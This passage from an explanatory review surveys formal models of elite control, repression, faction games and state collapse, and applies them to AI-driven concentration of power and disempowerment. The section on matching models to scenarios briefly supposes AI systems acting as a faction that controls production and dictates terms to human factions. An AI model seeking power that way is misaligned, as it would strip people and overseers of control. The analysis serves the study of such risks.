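more in a democracy than in a dictatorship, which exactly cancels the citizens' advantage. The elite is then equally likely to get its way under either system.

Suppose η is 50 and there are 100 elite members. If φ is 1, each member has to spend an extra 0.5 to cancel the effect of the vote. If AI lets the same spending buy ten times as much political influence, φ is 10 and each has to spend only an extra 0.05. In the model, a rise in φ makes elite control more likely, and so does a fall in M, because each member of a small elite has more to gain. AI could plausibly cause both, which makes the model a good choice for studying the concentration of power in a country that still holds elections.

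Democracy does make a difference in a version of the model where the law limits what elite money can buy. The model could therefore help someone compare rules on the political use of AI. The evidence for it is indirect. Acemoglu cites research showing that democracies collect more taxes than other countries but may not have less inequality. This pattern fits the model, but it would also fit a democracy in which the middle class keeps most of the benefits.

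AI could also change what voters want. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models elites who pay to shift public opinion and finds that a single elite prefers a divided public. To win a majority for a policy, the elite has to persuade more than 30 per cent of the electorate if 80 per cent oppose it, but just over 1 per cent if 51 per cent oppose it. When persuasion is cheaper, the elite divides the public faster. If two elites compete, the one that is ahead may instead prefer a united public that its rival cannot easily win over. So the number of groups with access to persuasive AI may matter more than how persuasive it is. An analyst could use this model for scenarios in which people can still vote but others use AI to shape their opinions.

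Before voters lose their power, they might use it to slow automation. Jacobs and Zamparelli, in *Towards a Political Economy of Automation*, find that when wealth is more concentrated than labour, a democracy chooses less automation than a free market would, because most voters live mainly on wages. Roy and Saha, whose work Acemoglu and colleagues summarize, let voters choose taxes as well. The outcome in their model is either full automation with redistribution or moderate automation without it. Both models assume that governments carry out what voters decide, so they are suitable only for the period when governments still do.

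### Owners who can choose repression

*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent model for the intelligence curse because it shows how much popular leverage matters. A firm that replaces its workers keeps the profit, but all owners of capital share the added risk of revolt, so firms automate more than the owners would like as a group. If a government run by the owners can only regulate automation, it chooses the level that maximises total wages, purely out of fear of revolt. If it can repress people instead, it automates even more than would maximise the country's output.

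The model also implies how cheap repression has to be. As capital accumulates, nearly all income goes to its owners, and the tax rate they choose in order to buy workers off approaches half of output. Repression costs them a share R of output and fails with probability χ. They always end up choosing it if

(1 − χ)(1 − R) > 1/2

unless the threat of revolt is so weak that redistribution could remove it completely. If repression fails 5 per cent of the time, they choose it whenever it costs less than about 47 per cent of output. Few governments have ever spent that much on their police and armies, so on these assumptions repression would be affordable even without AI surveillance.

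The effect of automation on how many rebels a revolt needs, which the model leaves out, is easy to add. Acemoglu and colleagues treat a government's strength as the share of potential rebels who must join for a revolt to succeed. In the simple version, this is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose AI stretches the range from 0 to T. A strength above 1 then means that the government would survive even if every potential rebel joined. If its chance of survival in the simple version is P, its new chance is

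(T − 1 + P) / T

| Survival chance in the simple version (P) | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 80% | 92% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 86% |
| 0% (wages have vanished) | 0% | 50% | 80% |

Without T in the model, a government whose people earn nothing is certain to fall. With T at 5, it has an 80 per cent chance of surviving. Nobody has measured T, but a researcher who leaves it out is assuming that AI does nothing to help governments control crowds.

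### Factions within the elite

The models so far mostly treat the elite as one group, so they are a poor fit for a coup by a few people against everyone else. *Inequality, unrest and the failure of states* (Lawson and Oak, 2018) models a state as a game between factions. All factions start each round with equal resources. Those that cooperate pool their resources and divide them according to power, while those that defect keep their own, minus a penalty. Resources bring more power, so as long as everyone cooperates, the strongest faction keeps getting stronger.

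In their main example, each of 11 factions brings 9.1 per cent of the resources, and the penalty for leaving is 2 per cent, so a faction that leaves keeps 7.1 per cent. Suppose the leader has 28.2 per cent of the power, nine factions have 7.2 per cent each, and the weakest has 7.0 per cent. The weakest leaves. That shrinks the pool, so the nine would get only 7.04 per cent each by staying, and they all leave too. Lawson and Oak conclude that a state is least stable when its leadership is most powerful, because everyone else is then close to the point of leaving.

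It follows from their rules that if the other factions are equally strong, the first one leaves when the leader's share of power exceeds

1/N + (N − 1) × penalty

where N is the number of factions. With 11 factions and a penalty of 2 per cent, the limit is 29 per cent. If AI let the leader punish defectors more effectively and the penalty rose to 5 per cent, the limit would be 59 per cent. At about 9 per cent, a defector would lose everything, and the leader could take nearly all the power without driving anyone away. So AI could make a dominant faction much safer than the dominant factions of the past.

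Lawson and Oak also model two factions that plan ahead. Both factions do better by taking turns leading than by always fighting for the lead, but each is tempted to let the other give way. Lawson and Oak compare taking turns to democratic parties alternating in power. The arrangement depends on the loser getting another chance. If one side could use AI to win permanently, neither could safely let the other lead.

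Their historical evidence consists of cases that fit the model, such as the unrest under the pharaoh Akhenaten and the civil war that followed Caesar's conquest of Gaul. They do not count powerful leaders who stayed secure, and they acknowledge that they have not tested the model against data. They did vary its assumptions, such as by adding chance events and poor decisions, and small amounts of either made little difference. The result therefore does not depend on one exact set of rules, but real states may still behave differently. The model also leaves out a leader who destroys rebel factions before others can join them, as an AI-aided coup might allow.

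In *Circulation of Elites in an Adaptive Network Model*, the physicists Jochim and Bornholdt (2025) explain why dominant groups fall even though having power helps them gain more. They represent members of the upper class as points in a network. Each member has a political view, and links show who depends on whom. At each step, the computer picks a person and someone that person depends on. If they disagree, the more powerful one replaces the other with a supporter. If they agree, the more powerful one gains another dependant. People also adopt completely new views at a rate α, and random links appear between them.

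A few people with many dependants hold a dominant group together. When they fall, another view can take over, or there can be a long period of disunity. In a simplified version, the dominant group's share of the elite settles at

1 − α/p

where p is the chance that one person replaces another when the two meet. If α reaches p, no group can dominate. If α is 0, one group holds all the positions forever.

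The results for AI therefore depend on whether new political ideas can still enter the elite. They also depend on random links, because a minor official with the right information can bring down a minister. If rulers replaced their human subordinates with obedient AI systems, they might eliminate both threats to their power, and with them the process that has replaced elites in the past.

Jochim and Bornholdt also found that the views of the ten people with the most dependants help predict changes in the whole network. Someone worried about a coup could similarly track the few people who control the most capable AI systems. But there is hardly any good data on political power, and people who misuse power try to hide the misuse.

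A related paper by the same physicists, *Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics* (Jochim and Bornholdt, 2026), does use historical data. It simulates opinions spreading between neighbours and compares the results with records of violence in China, the United States and eleven European societies. Violent periods clearly cluster in China and the United States, but the European records show little clustering. In both China and the United States, violence rises faster and faster to a peak, as opinion changes do in the model. It then falls in a roughly straight line in China, as in the model, but not in the United States.

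This modestly supports the idea that conflict spreads until no one is left to recruit. The model can't help decide whether AI could make a regime permanent, because it assumes that people never return to an opinion they have given up and that new opinions keep arriving, which together guarantee that every regime falls.

### Elites who live on other people's work

HANDY, short for "human and nature dynamics", became famous in 2014 as a model of the collapse of civilization. Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014), in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, divide people into commoners, who produce everything, and elites, who only consume. The society's stored wealth changes each year by

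d × commoners × nature − what commoners consume − what elites consume

where d is how fast each worker turns natural resources into wealth. If 20 elites each consume 50 times as much as a commoner, they use as much as 1,000 commoners. When wealth runs short, the commoners starve first. The elites are protected for a while and may see no need for reform, but they starve too once there are too few workers to feed them. This collapse can happen even while nature is recovering. In another kind, people exhaust nature itself.

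In HANDY, the elites cannot survive without the commoners. The obvious way to add AI is to replace "commoners" in the first term with "commoners + machines". With enough machines, production continues after the commoners have starved, and the elites are safe. This small change turns a model of general collapse into one in which only ordinary people are ruined. *Linking "Micro" to "Macro" Models of State Breakdown* (Turchin, Gavrilets and Goldstone, 2017) describes the Selfish Elite Model, an older model by Turchin in which elites also depend on commoners. The elites multiply by taking resources from commoners, and they pass some of those resources on to the state. Without commoners, both the elites and the state run out of resources.

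The main criticism of HANDY is that Motesharrei and colleagues did not fit it to data from any real society. They chose its parameters to show the different kinds of collapse, so it cannot show which kind is likely. It has no government, and its commoners never revolt, however hungry they are. It is useful only for checking whether another model assumes that elites need workers.

### The age of states

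In the study with the most data, *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues collected the start and end dates of more than 300 premodern states. They used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study the risk of death, to estimate the hazard at each age. The hazard is the chance that a state that has lasted that long will end soon. It rose steeply during roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off.

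A state with a hazard of 0.2 per cent a year has a 90 per cent chance of lasting another fifty years. At 0.8 per cent, its chance is 67 per cent. If the hazard never changed with age, old states would be as safe as new ones, so the finding is evidence that states became more fragile as they aged. Scheffer and colleagues suggest growing inequality, damage to the environment and institutions that enrich a few, among other causes, but their analysis uses only the dates, so it does not show why fragility increased.

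Luke Kemp, one of the co-authors, argues in his 2025 book *Goliath's Curse* that inequality makes states fragile. He thinks rulers could dominate people where resources such as stored grain were easy to seize, a few people could monopolise weapons, and the land was hard to leave. As elites took more, they fought each other, and ordinary people had less reason to defend the state. Skeletons show that many of a state's subjects were better off after it fell.

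Kemp's third condition concerns whether people can leave, which the other models omit. People who can leave have leverage, so rulers have to treat them better. AI fits his conditions uncomfortably well. The most advanced systems run in a small number of data centres, automated weapons need few operators, and people may have nowhere to go that AI does not reach. But his argument is a broad historical one, and the objections historians make to Turchin could also be made to it. The societies he describes were also fragile partly because people refused to defend their rulers, and rulers with automated armies would not need that defence.

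Survival analysis has a more basic problem as a tool for studying disempowerment. It counts a state's survival as a success, so a government that used AI to make itself permanent would have the lowest hazard on record.

### Matching models to scenarios

In all these models, only people hold power. The simplest way to represent AI systems that hold power themselves is to make them a faction in Lawson and Oak's game. If the AI faction controlled most production, it could leave the pool and lose little, while the human factions would have to accept whatever terms it offered. This only roughly represents gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over decisions without noticing any rival faction.

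| Scenario | Start with | Add |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced graduates | Ψ, for pressure over decades | The elite network, for which group might take over |
| Gradual disempowerment | Acemoglu and Robinson's model of bought influence, for votes that stop mattering | The faction game, with AI systems as a faction |
| Intelligence curse | *Automation and Repression*, with T as well as wages changing | The revolution condition, for when people can still win lasting rights |
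| Seizure of power by a small group | The faction game, for when rivals can still resist | The coup extension of *Automation and Repression* |

Combining everything in one large model would be a mistake. Turchin and colleagues warn that a model with more than four or five equations and 15 to 20 parameters becomes very hard to understand. They recommend separate models for slow pressures and fast outbreaks of violence, linked where one affects the other. The same approach works for pressure and leverage. A researcher should run the two models together when the same change in AI might push pressure and leverage in opposite directions.

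In the earlier scenario, where the relative wage halves in ten years, Ψ rises to 2.6 times its starting value. Labour's share of income falls from 50 to 25 per cent, which in *Automation and Repression* lowers a government's chance of survival from 50 to 17 per cent. Both models indicate growing danger to the government. But if AI also raises T from 1 to 5, the government's chance of survival becomes 83 per cent, while Ψ stays at 2.6 times its starting value. The chance of survival stays at 50 per cent if T rises to about 1.7, which means that in 40 per cent of cases no revolt could succeed, however many people joined.

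The starting chance and T are both invented, so these percentages are not forecasts. They do show that a forecaster would have to find out whether AI is increasing governments' ability to resist overthrow faster than it is increasing people's desire to overthrow them.
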